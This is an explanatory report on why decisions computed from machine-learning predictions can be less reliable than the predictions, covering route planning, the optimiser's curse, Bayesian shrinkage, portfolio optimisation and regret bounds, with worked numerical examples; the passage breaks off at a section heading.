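# Why decisions computed from machine-learning predictions can be less reliable than the predictions

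## What the pipeline is and how its decisions are judged

Many automated decisions come from a two-stage pipeline. First, a predictor, which is a model learned from data, estimates unknown quantities, such as how long a road will take to drive, how many coats a shop will sell or how well a treatment will work. Then an optimiser, usually a conventional algorithm, treats these estimates as true and returns the option that looks best. Researchers in operations research, the mathematical study of planning problems, call this pipeline "predict-then-optimize". *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) lists routing, inventory control, recommendation, pricing, matching and healthcare operations among the pipeline's uses.

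The computer scientist Yaron Singer has argued that decisions made in this way deserve less trust than the predictions they rest on, and that the cause is mathematical rather than poor engineering. Liu holds that good predictions do not in general guarantee good choices by an algorithm that picks the best predicted option, in theory or in practice, though Liu grants that it is natural to expect them to. How often and how badly this expectation fails depends a good deal on what one measures.

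### Route planning as a pipeline

Navigation apps are the most familiar case, and the one Singer uses. The road network becomes a graph, with junctions as points and road segments as the links between them. The predictor gives each link a weight, which is the time it expects a car to take on that segment. A shortest-path algorithm then finds the route from start to destination with the smallest total weight. Dijkstra's algorithm, the classic one, works outwards from the start. At each step it finalizes the route to whichever remaining junction it can reach soonest, and it stops once the route to the destination is final. No other route has a smaller predicted time, so if the chosen route turns out not to be the fastest, the error is in the weights.

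In *Why is My Route Different Today?*, Schild, Gollapudi and colleagues (2025), several of them at Google Research, model the output of a routing service in this way and treat a closed road as a link with a very large weight. Lau (2020) explains in *Google Maps 101* that Google estimates the weights by combining historical traffic patterns with live conditions. Traffic on a Californian freeway may typically move at 65 miles an hour in the early morning and at 15 to 20 in the late afternoon, and the model has to predict the change before the driver gets there.

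A commercial service has more parts than the textbook pipeline. According to Lau, Google also considers road quality and how direct a road is, so the recommended route may not be the one with the shortest predicted time. *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes an arrival-time model that starts from a route suggested by an earlier system. The model predicts the time for strings of about 20 segments at once, because errors can accumulate when separate predictions for segments of 50 to 100 metres are added up. Still, somewhere in such a service an algorithm compares predicted times and picks a route, and this report is about that step.

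### Three ways to measure what went wrong

Some notation helps here. Let x stand for an option, such as a route, and let f(x) be its true value, here the driving time in minutes. The function f is the objective. The predictor supplies an estimate of it, f̂ ("f-hat"), and the optimiser sees only the estimate. It returns x̂, the option with the smallest f̂. The option that really is best, with the smallest f, is x*. (Where the aim is to maximise something, such as profit, "smallest" becomes "largest" and the differences below change sign.)

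The prediction error of an option x is f̂(x) − f(x). The mean absolute error, a common measure of a predictor's accuracy, is the average of |f̂(x) − f(x)| over many options. Disappointment is f(x̂) − f̂(x̂), or how much worse the chosen option x̂ turns out than predicted. Regret is f(x̂) − f(x*), or how much worse x̂ is than the best available option x*. Regret is never negative because no option is better than x*, but disappointment can be negative, for example when a route takes less time than predicted.

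Suppose that a driver has three routes to choose from:

| Route | True time | Predicted time | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 33 | +3 |
| Second | 31 | 31 | 0 |
| Third | 32 | 28 | −4 |

The optimiser picks the third route, which is actually the slowest. The mean absolute error of the predictions is (3 + 0 + 4) / 3, or about 2.3 minutes. The driver expected 28 minutes and needed 32, so the disappointment is 4 minutes. The first route would have taken 30, so the regret is 2 minutes. The driver will notice the disappointment, but probably nobody will notice the regret, because nobody drove the other routes at that hour.

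Whether this decision is less reliable than the predictions behind it depends on the measure. Its disappointment of 4 is larger than the predictions' 2.3, but its regret of 2 is smaller. The example is far too small to show what usually happens.

A predictor with a larger mean absolute error can lead to a better decision. If the predictor overstates every route by ten minutes, the predictions are 40, 41 and 42. The mean absolute error rises to 10 minutes, but the optimiser now picks the fastest route and the driver arrives early. If the predictor instead overstates only the first route, by a minute and a half, the predictions are 31.5, 31 and 32. The mean absolute error falls to half a minute, but the optimiser picks the second route, with a regret of 1 minute.

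The same thing can happen when a model is fitted to a whole dataset. Liu gives an example with two routes, one that always costs 1 and one whose cost varies with conditions such as the weather, described by a single number between 0 and 8. The right choice depends only on where the variable route's cost crosses 1. In Liu's data, this happens when the conditions number is near 1. The curve that best fits the recorded costs puts the crossing at 4, so drivers who follow it take the wrong route whenever conditions are between 1 and 4. A curve that fits much worse puts the crossing near 1 and gives almost perfect decisions.

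Accurate predictions and good decisions are compatible. When the cost of an option is the sum of the costs of its parts, as the time of a route is the sum of the times of its segments, Liu shows that knowing the average cost of each part under the given conditions is enough to choose the option that is best on average. A predictor that got those averages exactly right would leave no gap between the quality of its predictions and the quality of the decisions. The gap arises because every predictor gets them slightly wrong.

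### The regret of a working route planner

Few studies measure regret on real roads, because this requires the travel times of routes the driver did not take. Oriel Singer, Bistritz and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Cyclostationarity Predictive Routing Is Almost as Good as Real-Time Data-based Routing*, had such data for about 5,000 arterial road segments in Seoul over roughly a year. Their simple predictor learns 25 spatial patterns of traffic from one month of data and assumes that the strength of each pattern repeats from week to week. At every junction, the system reruns Dijkstra's algorithm on the predicted times and takes the first segment of the resulting route. The paper compares these trips with trips planned the same way from live traffic data, for 4.6 million combinations of start, destination and hour, leaving out trips of under half an hour.

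The predicted routes took 1.23 minutes longer on average. One trip in ten took over 3.91 minutes longer, and one in a hundred took over 11.85 minutes longer. Routes planned on traffic data only ten minutes old still took 1.15 minutes longer on average, so nearly current data would have saved about five seconds per trip. Most of the delay came from traffic that a planner with that data would also have misjudged.

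These figures probably understate the pipeline's regret somewhat, because they compare the predicted route with live rerouting and not with the best possible route. Live rerouting also makes mistakes. It may, for example, send a car on a detour around a jam that soon clears. In about a quarter of the trips the predicted route was faster, which would be impossible if regret were measured against the best possible route, as defined above. Regret by that definition must therefore be at least as large as the figures that Singer and colleagues report. Even so, an average loss of a minute or so on a drive of more than half an hour is modest, and the rare loss of twelve minutes is the more serious finding.

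### How predictors earn their reputation for accuracy

Singer's comparison also depends on how reliable the prediction itself is. A predictor learns from training data, a collection of past cases with known outcomes, such as recorded drives and how long they took. Developers keep some recorded cases out of training and measure the predictor's error on them, which is called the held-out test error. It is a fair measure of performance only on cases similar to the recorded ones.

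Distribution shift is a difference between the cases in the training data and the cases the predictor is used on. The lockdowns of early 2020 caused a severe shift. Lau reports that traffic worldwide fell by up to half. Google responded by changing its models to favour patterns from the previous two to four weeks over older ones.

An optimiser can cause a similar mismatch even when the world hasn't changed. Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2015) point out in *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* that learning theory evaluates a predictor on the same distribution its training data came from, whereas an optimisation algorithm can select any option. It may well select one unlike any in the records.

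Lau states that Google's arrival times were accurate for over 97% of trips, but doesn't say how close a prediction had to be to count as accurate. Because the figure covers trips that people made, it offers some reassurance about disappointment. It doesn't measure regret, because a service could predict the time of every route it recommends exactly and still recommend the slower route.

### Where the claim comes from

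Singer came to the problem when his own start-up's system kept giving wrong answers. Calcalist's *The man who's restoring common logic to artificial intelligence* recounts that he founded the company, Bidwave, during his doctoral studies at Berkeley to identify influential people on social media. In *How To Make AI Safer & More Reliable*, a 2023 interview on the podcast *What's Your Problem*, he recalled that he could not work out why the answers were wrong. He had tried to prove mathematically that the approach was right, expecting the proof to be easy, but did not find one and began to suspect a deeper reason. The anecdote explains where the research question came from, but it is weak evidence because a young company's software can go wrong in many ways.

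The task has the same two stages as route planning. First, a model estimates from past data how likely each person is to pass a message on to each acquaintance. Then an algorithm picks the group of, say, ten people whose messages should reach the largest audience. The number of options makes this task harder. A thousand people contain more than 10²³ groups of ten, almost none of which have been observed acting together. A group's value is also not the sum of its members' values, because their audiences overlap.

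In 2015 Singer, then at Harvard, gave a talk on the general problem. In the abstract of *Some Limitations and Possibilities Toward Data-Driven Optimization*, he asked how guarantees on predictions translate to guarantees on decisions. He answered that in some cases they do not, either because the standard notions of successful learning are too weak or because small estimation errors lead to poor outcomes. In the same year Balkanski and colleagues proved that some objectives can be learned accurately from data but not optimised from it. Singer told Calcalist that many colleagues at first insisted the results could not be right.

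The popular version of the claim is much broader. Jacob Goldstein, the host of *What's Your Problem*, asked whether a machine-learning model with a decision algorithm on top was "fundamentally unreliable", and Singer agreed. Singer himself called the quality of such decisions "very poor". He gave map directions as an example, and when Goldstein asked whether he should trust them less, Singer said yes, "from a fundamental mathematical perspective".

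By then Singer had a commercial interest in the matter. In 2019 he had founded Robust Intelligence, which sold automated tests for AI models and an "AI firewall" to screen their inputs, and which Cisco acquired in October 2024. This interest does not discredit the theorems, which predate the company and rest on their proofs, but it is a reason for care with the broader claim. Most of the failures he describes in the interview come from bad inputs or distribution shift: a year of birth entered in place of an age, prices in yen taken for dollars, and a house-buying business at the property company Zillow whose models were trained on data gathered before the pandemic. These are real problems, and the company's tests check for them, but they make a prediction worse whether or not an optimiser uses it, so they do not show that deciding is less reliable than predicting.

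### What "less reliable" could mean

Singer's claim, then, can be read in at least three ways, and evidence for one of them may be worth little for another.

"Less reliable" may mean that the chosen option tends to turn out worse than predicted. One can test this by comparing the prediction errors on the options the optimiser chose with the errors on options in general. If the chosen options turn out worse than predicted more often, or by more, the pipeline overstates how good its choices are. It may still be choosing well, since an option can be worse than predicted and better than every alternative.

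It may instead mean that the choice is far from the best one available. This is a claim about regret, and it matters most to anyone deciding whether to use the pipeline at all. It is harder to check, because the true values of the rejected options usually remain unknown. The measurements from Seoul are one exception. For ordinary map directions, they give the claim little support on average and somewhat more on the worst trips.

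Or it may mean that no guarantee is possible in the worst case. For some kinds of objective, every algorithm that works from past data alone will choose very badly in some cases, even with as much data as is practical to collect. Only a proof can establish this, and good performance in practice does not refute it. But the proof does not show how often the bad cases occur, or whether any real road network is among them. Singer's appeal to a fundamental mathematical perspective fits this reading best. The theorem alone gives a driver no reason to expect a bad journey tomorrow, though he would naturally understand advice to trust his map less in that way.

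## Choosing the highest prediction favours overestimates

In the three-route example, the optimiser picked the route whose driving time the predictor had understated most. Optimisers do this systematically. An option can have the best estimate because it is good or because its error is favourable, and the estimates alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that anyone who always takes the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased, a tendency called the optimiser's curse.

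### The proof

From here on, higher values are better, so disappointment is f̂(x̂) − f(x̂) and regret is f(x*) − f(x̂). An estimate is unbiased if the mean of f̂(x) over many repetitions of the analysis would equal f(x). The proof has three steps.

1. The winning estimate, f̂(x̂), is at least as high as f̂(x*), the estimate of the option that really is best, because the optimiser takes the highest estimate.
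2. The mean of f̂(x*) is f(x*), because the estimate is unbiased and the errors have no influence on which option really is best.
3. The true value of the best option, f(x*), is at least as high as f(x̂), the true value of the winner.

This gives E[f̂(x̂)] ≥ f(x*) ≥ E[f(x̂)], where E is the mean over all possible errors. The estimate for x̂ is on average at least as high as its true value, and strictly higher unless the best option always has the top estimate. Unbiasedness doesn't prevent this, because it only applies to an option chosen before the errors are known, and the errors help determine which option is x̂.

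The same inequality also shows that, with unbiased estimates, disappointment is on average at least as large as regret. Expected disappointment is the first term minus the last, and expected regret is the middle term minus the last. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) state in *Valuing Winners* that disappointment minus regret equals the amount by which the winning estimate exceeds the true value of the best option.

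### More options, more disappointment

Smith and Winkler calculated the expected disappointment for up to ten options, assuming that all options are equally good and that their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The last row of the table extends the calculation to a hundred options.

| Number of options | Expected disappointment, in standard deviations of the error |
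|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

If a planner compares ten equally fast routes and the errors in its predicted travel times have a standard deviation of five minutes, the route it picks will on average take nearly eight minutes longer than predicted.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) derives the growth from a formula. If each estimate has probability F(v) of being no higher than v, then the highest of n independent estimates has probability F(v)ⁿ of being no higher than v, because all n must be no higher than v. A single normally distributed estimate is more than one standard deviation too high about 16% of the time. Among ten such estimates, at least one is that far too high about 82% of the time, and the optimiser will pick one of those.

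The expected disappointment grows slowly with the number of options. Going from two options to ten adds about one standard deviation, and so does going from ten to a hundred. For n options, the expected disappointment can't exceed √(2 ln n) standard deviations, which is little more than five for a million options and about ten for the 10²³ groups of ten people in Singer's influence problem. These figures assume normal errors. If very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, disappointment can grow much faster.

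### Real differences and shared errors

Options are rarely equally good, and real differences between them reduce the disappointment. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values lie a fixed distance apart, using estimation errors with a standard deviation of 1. The figures below come from their 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, because a programming mistake made the disappointment figures in the 2006 article too low. For a separation of 1, for example, the article gave 0.22 instead of 0.54.

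| Distance between neighbouring true values | Probability of choosing the best option | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 59% | 0.71 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

When one option is much better than the others, it usually has the highest prediction despite any errors, and that prediction is then no more likely to be too high than too low.

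Regret, unlike disappointment, is greatest at intermediate separations, where the options differ enough for a mistake to matter but not enough for the estimates to rank them reliably. It is zero in the first row, where disappointment is greatest, because the three options are equally good. At a separation of 1, the optimiser chooses wrongly 27% of the time and each mistake loses 1 or 2, so the average regret is at least 0.27. At a separation of 3, each mistake loses at least 3, but mistakes are so rare that the average regret is only about 0.06.

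Errors that all options share do less harm than independent ones. Smith and Winkler's example has two equally good options, each with an estimate that is either too high or too low by the same fixed amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, and the chosen option's estimate is too high by half the fixed amount on average. If both estimates are always wrong in the same direction, the chosen option's estimate is too high half the time and too low the other half, so the expected disappointment is zero. A predictor that misjudges the effect of rain on every road makes errors of this kind. Errors in opposite directions do more harm than independent ones. If the predictor misjudges how traffic will divide between two parallel roads, one will look too fast and the other too slow, and the optimiser will send the driver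 down the first.

### When disappointment costs something

In *The optimizer's curse*, Andrew Gelman (2026) stresses that choosing the option with the highest estimate biases the forecast but does not necessarily make the decision worse. He considers a series of choices between two options. Suppose these are two treatments for each of several types of patient. It is sensible to choose the treatment with the higher estimated benefit for each type, but it is a mistake to report the average of those higher estimates as the benefit patients can expect, because it will be too high.

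This defence works as long as the estimates serve only to rank the options. But people often use the winning estimate for a second decision too. Berman and colleagues describe companies that test new versions of a product against a well-tuned existing one. The best new version has to beat the old one by enough to justify the switch, and an inflated estimate can make a switch look worthwhile when it isn't. A similar bias inflates the estimated value of a whole policy when analysts choose and evaluate it on the same data.

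Suppose several oil companies bid at auction for the same drilling rights, and each bids about what its engineers think the oil is worth. The company with the highest estimate wins, but that estimate is probably too high, so the company probably pays too much. Economists call this the winner's curse. Capen, Clapp and Campbell analysed it in 1971 in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology*, long before the optimiser's curse had a name. Similarly, when a contract goes to the lowest bidder, the winner is likely to have underestimated its costs. The mathematics is much the same in both curses, although in an auction many parties estimate one value, while an optimiser compares one party's estimates of many values. The practical difference is that a bidder loses money directly from its overestimate, because the estimate sets its bid.

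### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to correct the estimates before choosing, with Bayes' rule. The analyst first states a prior, which is a distribution of the values that options of this kind usually have. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with each estimate. If the prior is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the error of the estimate is normal with standard deviation σ, the corrected value is

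m + w × (f̂(x) − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The correction pulls every estimate towards the prior mean, and it pulls noisy estimates harder. Statisticians call this shrinkage.

Suppose the prior mean is 5 and the prior standard deviation is 2. Option A has an estimate of 10 with an error of 1, and option B has an estimate of 12 with an error of 5. For A, the weight w is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8, and the corrected value is 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 9.0. For B, w is 4 / (4 + 25), or about 0.14, and the corrected value is 5 + 0.14 × 7, or about 6.0. A is therefore the better choice after correction, even though B has the higher raw estimate. B's estimate is so imprecise that most of its excess over the prior mean is probably error.

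If the prior is right, choosing the option with the highest corrected value causes no disappointment on average. An option's corrected value is its mean true value given all the estimates, so it already accounts for that option having the highest corrected value.

When all estimates are equally noisy and share one prior, w is the same for every option, so shrinkage changes the forecasts but not their ranking. For example, if ten options are drawn from the prior above and each estimate has an error of 2, the winning estimate will average about 9.4, the winner's true value about 7.2, and the true value of the best option about 8.1. The expected disappointment is therefore 2.2 and the expected regret 0.9. Shrinkage removes all of the expected disappointment but none of the regret, because the optimiser still picks the same option. Only better estimates would reduce the regret.

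The curse therefore harms the decision itself most when some predictions are noisier than others. A reader's comment below the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example. One box holds 50 gold coins and is labelled correctly. Nine others hold 45 coins each, but their labels carry random errors of up to 19 in either direction, and in the commenter's draw they ranged from 36 to 60. Whoever takes the box marked 60 gets 45 coins, which is 15 fewer than the label (the disappointment) and 5 fewer than the best box holds (the regret). The correctly labelled box loses because it is compared with the highest of nine noisy labels. A two-stage pipeline can make the same mistake when its predictor was trained on much less data about some options than others.

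### How much depends on the prior

The accuracy of the correction depends on the prior. If the true values of such options have a standard deviation of 10 instead of 2, the corrected values become about 9.95 for A and 10.6 for B, so B ranks above A. The ranking reverses at a standard deviation of about 7.7. It also reverses if the standard deviation stays at 2 but typical options are worth 10 instead of 5, since A then stays at 10.0 while B comes out at about 10.3. Two analysts with different priors can therefore apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same data and recommend different options. A prior that is too wide corrects too little and leaves some of the disappointment.

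With many similar options, most of the prior can be estimated from the data. The variance of the estimates (the square of their standard deviation) is the variance of the true values plus that of the errors. If a thousand estimates have a variance of 29 and the errors are known to have a variance of 25, the true values must have a variance of about 4, which is the prior variance in the example. Hierarchical Bayesian methods build this step into the analysis. Smith and Winkler use them, as does an earlier paper by Gelman with Rogard and Lu. These methods help much less with a one-off choice among four unlike projects, which provide little data for estimating the prior, and the analyst must still know how large the errors are.

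Some corrections do not need a prior. Berman and colleagues compared several of them in simulated experiments with two treatments. In cross-fitting, the analyst uses one part of the data to pick the winner and another part to estimate its value, so the luck that helped it win does not affect the estimate. This gave the least biased forecasts when the treatments were equal or nearly so. When they differed a lot, the uncorrected estimate was the least biased, because the better treatment nearly always won. The uncorrected estimate also gave the lowest regret whenever the treatments differed at all, because it uses all the data to find the better treatment, whereas splitting the data leaves less for that choice. Corrections can also make an estimate more variable, so a manager who insists on strong evidence may turn down a treatment that is an improvement.

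### Portfolios as a test

In these examples the optimiser chooses from a list. It can do more harm when it can combine options in any proportion. The bias also arises without a list or a separate predictor. If an algorithm minimises the average cost over recorded cases, the decision it finds will, on average, have a lower cost on those cases than its true cost. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates this bias to both the optimiser's curse and overfitting, the tendency of a learned model to fit chance patterns in its training data.

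Investment has the longest record of using such a pipeline. In 1952, Harry Markowitz proposed that investors should divide their wealth to get the best trade-off between the portfolio's expected return and its variance. This "mean-variance" method needs the expected return and variance of every asset and the correlation of every pair, which investors usually estimate from past returns. Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, objected that the method tends to maximise the effects of errors in these inputs, and that without constraints it can do worse than investing equally in every asset. He recommended keeping the method but adjusting the inputs and adding constraints.

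Errors can be measured exactly in a simulation, because the true values are known. *Computing Efficient Frontiers using Estimated Parameters* (Broadie) simulated 24 months of returns for five invented securities and optimised portfolios using estimates from those returns. The portfolio with the highest estimated return consisted of a single security, with an estimated return of 4.2% a month and a true expected return of 1.4%. The disappointment, the gap between those two figures, was 2.8 percentage points a month. The best of the five securities had a true expected return of 2.2%, so the regret was 0.8 points. Portfolios chosen for the lowest variance came much closer to the true optimum, because that choice doesn't use estimated returns.

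DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, tested the method on real data. They compared 14 ways of optimising a portfolio with the rule of dividing wealth equally among all N assets, using seven sets of monthly returns. For each month, they estimated the inputs from the preceding 120 months, computed the portfolio and recorded what it earned in the following month. Their main yardstick was the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a risk-free investment, divided by its standard deviation. These are the monthly ratios for the basic mean-variance method in three of the datasets:

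| Assets | Optimised with hindsight | Optimised on past data | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industry sectors | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| National stock indexes | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| US shares grouped by size and valuation, with four factor portfolios | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

The hindsight column overstates the method's performance because each portfolio is evaluated on the same returns used to construct it, so the last column is a fairer comparison. The optimiser could have chosen equal weighting, so any shortfall against it is regret, and the basic method fell short in every dataset reported. None of the 14 methods was consistently better than equal weighting. The evidence that they were worse is weaker, because the study found the difference to be statistically insignificant, as *Can Volatility Solve the Naive Portfolio Puzzle?* (2020) points out.

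DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated that, for 25 assets typical of the US stock market, the basic method would need over 3,000 months (250 years) of data before it could be expected to win. For 50 assets, it would need over 6,000 months. Investors commonly use five or ten years of data. Estimating expected returns caused most of the difficulty.

Bayesian shrinkage, the textbook remedy, helped surprisingly little. The standard version did only slightly better than the basic method and had a lower Sharpe ratio than equal weighting in all but one of the datasets reported. It moved the portfolios towards the best ones but left them much closer to the error-ridden ones. The most successful approach ignored the estimated returns, minimised the variance and prohibited short selling (selling borrowed assets).

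### Wild weights, milder losses

Critics of the "error maximization" charge have a point too. According to Michaud's 2019 comment, Mark Kritzman's 2006 article *Are Optimizers Error Maximizers?* dismissed the charge as hype based on two example portfolios. A later book chapter, *Error Maximization*, calls it a fallacy that optimised portfolios are hypersensitive to input errors, but grants that optimisers put too much money into assets with overestimated returns.

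An example from DeMiguel and colleagues shows how both sides can be right. Two assets each have an expected return of 8% a year and a volatility (the standard deviation of the return) of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the optimiser recommends putting 635% of the investor's wealth into it and selling short the second to the value of 535%. These weights are absurd, but the assets are so alike that the two positions largely offset each other. The portfolio's true expected return is still 8%, and its volatility rises from about 20% to 26%. The error affects the forecast of the portfolio's return, which is over 14%, more than it affects the portfolio itself. The calculation leaves out trading costs, which would make such positions more harmful.

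*The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the comparison with data up to 2023, after trading costs. Again no method beat equal weighting in every case, but more methods than before beat it in some cases. With a 120-month window, the basic method had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42, against 0.19 for equal weighting, on the dataset of shares grouped by size and valuation plus four factor portfolios. On industries, it had 0.06 against 0.22. Banning short selling made the basic method far steadier. Its Sharpe ratio was then higher than that of equal weighting in five of six datasets, although only two of those differences were statistically significant, even at the lenient 10% level.

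Portfolios are a hard test for a pipeline because monthly returns are extremely noisy and short selling lets the optimiser multiply an error several times over, for example by putting 635% of the portfolio in one asset and minus 535% in another. Route planning has these problems less, since traffic is far more regular than the stock market and a route can't be given a negative share.

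## When a prediction error changes the decision, and what it costs

In the example of two nearly identical assets, an error of one percentage point produced an absurd portfolio but a fairly small loss. A prediction error causes regret only if it changes the choice, and a short proof gives an upper limit on that regret.

### At most twice the largest error

Suppose that every option's prediction is within e of its true value. The regret is then at most 2e.

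1. The prediction for the winner, x̂, is at most e too high, so f(x̂) ≥ f̂(x̂) − e.
2. The winner has the highest prediction, so f̂(x̂) ≥ f̂(x*).
3. The prediction for the best option, x*, is at most e too low, so f̂(x*) ≥ f(x*) − e.

Together these give f(x̂) ≥ f(x*) − 2e. The proof doesn't use probability, so it holds whether the errors are random, systematic or chosen by an adversary.

Regret can reach 2e, so no smaller limit would be correct. For example, suppose e is 1 and two options are worth 10 and 8. If the predictor puts both at 9, they tie, and choosing the second loses 2. The disappointment is only 1, because no single prediction is off by more than that. Regret can be twice as large because it combines two errors, an overestimate of the chosen option and an underestimate of the best one.

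The best option's lead over the runner-up is called its margin. If the margin is more than 2e, the regret is zero, because the best option still has the highest prediction even when its prediction is e too low and every other prediction is e too high. More generally, an option that trails the best by more than 2e is never chosen.

The e in this proof must hold for every option the optimiser could choose. Accuracy on average is not enough, because one badly overestimated option can mislead the optimiser. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, give a version of the bound that does use an average, for problems where the cost of a plan is a weighted sum of predicted quantities, as in routing. Average regret is then at most 2B times the average prediction error, where B is the size of the largest plan (its length as a vector). The average is over the conditions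 in which the system has to decide, such as different days, and each day's error combines the errors in all the predicted quantities. A few days with bad predictions therefore do limited harm, but errors on roads that nobody drove count as much as errors on the others.

### How errors add up inside an option

Most options have many parts, and e is the error in their total. If a route has 20 road segments and each predicted time is off by up to half a minute, the total can be off by up to 10 minutes. The regret from choosing between two such routes could reach 20 minutes, but only if every prediction is half a minute too low on the chosen route and half a minute too high on the other.

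Independent errors partly cancel. If the predicted time for each of a route's 20 segments has an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 minutes, the error of the total has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √20, or about 2.2 minutes. For two such routes with no segment in common, the difference between their errors has a standard deviation of about 3.2 minutes. The optimiser picks the slower route if this difference reverses their predicted order. Suppose the errors are normally distributed. If one route is 2 minutes faster, the optimiser picks the slower one about 26% of the time, and the average regret over all trips is about half a minute. If it is 10 minutes faster, the optimiser picks the slower one less than once in a thousand trips. The decision between two routes is more reliable than the predictions, because the average regret never exceeds about 0.54 minutes, whatever the true difference,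 while each route's predicted time is off by 1.8 minutes on average.

Prediction errors on segments that both routes use don't affect the comparison, because they change both totals by the same amount. If the routes share 15 of their 20 segments, the worst possible regret falls from 20 minutes to 5.

An error that all segments share may still favour one route. A predictor that overstates the travel time of every segment by half a minute adds 10 minutes to a route of 20 segments but only 6 to a route of 12. The second route gets a 4-minute advantage only because the map divides it into fewer segments.

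### Why the best plan jumps

Many planning problems are linear. In these problems, a plan is a list of amounts, each amount adds to the total cost in proportion to its size, and the limits on the amounts are linear. With two amounts, the possible plans form a polygon, and with more amounts they form a many-sided solid. Moving across this shape in a straight line changes the cost at a constant rate, so some corner is always a best plan. As the predicted costs change, the same corner stays best until another becomes cheaper.

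Aldridge (2026) gives a minimal example in *Regret Equals Covariance*. The planner chooses an amount between 0 and 1, and each unit costs c, which may be negative. The best amount is 1 if c is negative and 0 if c is positive. A change in c from −0.01 to 0.01 therefore changes the best amount from 1 to 0.

The lowest achievable cost, however, changes continuously. It equals c when c is negative and 0 when c is positive, with a kink at zero. Aldridge proves the general case by supposing that the planner keeps the old plan when the costs change. That plan's total cost rises by at most the size of the change times the size of the largest plan, and the new best plan can't cost more than the old one at the new costs. Swapping the old and new costs in this argument limits how far the lowest cost can fall.

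At the point where the best plan switches, the old and new plans cost the same, so a prediction of −0.01 for a true cost of 0.01 makes the planner buy everything instead of nothing at a loss of only 0.01. If the true cost is 1, the same prediction causes the same change in plan but a loss of 1. The size of the change is therefore a poor guide to the regret. Large changes do more harm when changing the plan is itself expensive, for example when a depot has to reassign all its drivers, and the objective leaves that expense out.

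### When the prediction is part of a constraint

So far, the possible options have been known, and the predictions have affected only their estimated values. The bound of 2e depends on this. When a predicted quantity appears in a constraint, the chosen plan may turn out to be impossible.

Suppose a driver wants the cheapest route that reaches a ferry within 60 minutes. A free road takes 61 minutes, but the model predicts 59. A toll road takes 45. The optimiser picks the free road, and because of the two-minute error the driver misses the ferry and waits two hours for the next one. A one-minute error would have led to the same wait. Calculating regret in such a problem requires specifying what happens after a plan fails, such as a wait, a second delivery trip or a cancelled operation.

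Failures of this kind are common because the best plan usually uses some resource up to its limit. If a planner loads each of ten vans until its predicted weight reaches the limit, and the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, each van is overweight half the time. All ten are within their limits only about one day in a thousand. If the planner can also choose which parcels to send, the odds are probably worse, since parcels whose weights are underestimated look like better choices. Overestimating the weights only leaves some capacity unused, so it is often better to plan for slightly less than the limit.

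### Errors that cost little or nothing

The proof of the 2e bound also shows when errors are harmless. Regret is at most the chosen option's prediction error minus the best option's prediction error, so an error that adds the same amount to every option cancels out. Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking either. These errors can still change the decision if the optimiser also compares the predictions with a value that doesn't share the error. If the predicted times of all driving routes are 20% too long, the fastest route still ranks first, but the driver may take a train that is slower than driving.

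Many decisions are about an amount, such as a price or a dose, and the best choice often lies at the top of a smooth curve. Suppose a shop can sell 10 − p thousand items at a price of p dollars. Its revenue is p × (10 − p) thousand dollars, which is highest at a price of $5, where it equals $25,000. If a prediction error leads the shop to charge $5.10, it loses $10 of revenue. If it charges $5.50, it loses $250, which is 25 times as much for an error five times as large. Losses near a smooth optimum grow with the square of the error because the curve is nearly flat there. They also depend on how sharply the curve bends, which varies between problems. If this curve bent a hundred times as sharply, the 10-cent error would cost $1,000.

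A constraint can remove this protection. If the same shop has only four thousand items in stock, its best price is 6, at which it just sells out and takes 24. At 5.90 it still sells out but takes 23.6, so an error of 0.1 now costs 0.4, forty times as much as before.

Even larger errors can leave a yes-or-no choice unchanged. Suppose someone has to forecast whether it will rain, and the true probability is 0.9. A prediction of 0.6 is off by 0.3, but the forecast is still "rain", so the error does no harm. If the true probability is 0.51 and the prediction is 0.49, the forecast changes to "no rain" and is right 49% of the time instead of 51%, a loss of 0.02. A large error that crosses the 0.5 threshold can do much more harm. If the true probability is 0.9 and the prediction is 0.49, the error is 0.41 and the forecast is right 10% of the time instead of 90%, a loss of 0.8, or almost twice the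 error.

The factor of two disappears if the predictor estimates the difference between the two options directly, because there is then only one error. *When Does a Skill Add Value?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the decision whether to give an AI agent a "skill", a set of written instructions for a type of task. The predictor estimates how much the skill will raise the agent's chance of success. Regret never exceeds the error in that predicted gain, and it is often much smaller. For example, wrongly withholding a skill that would raise the chance from 50% to 51% does far less harm than withholding one that would raise it to 70%.

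Predicting the gain from a skill was also more useful than predicting success with it. Past gains ranked new tasks better in 12 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark that Xu and colleagues tested. The resulting decisions saved computation and did better than giving the skill to the same number of tasks chosen at random. But always using the skill gave a higher success rate than these decisions in 12 of the 15 combinations.

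### Poor probabilities, good classifications

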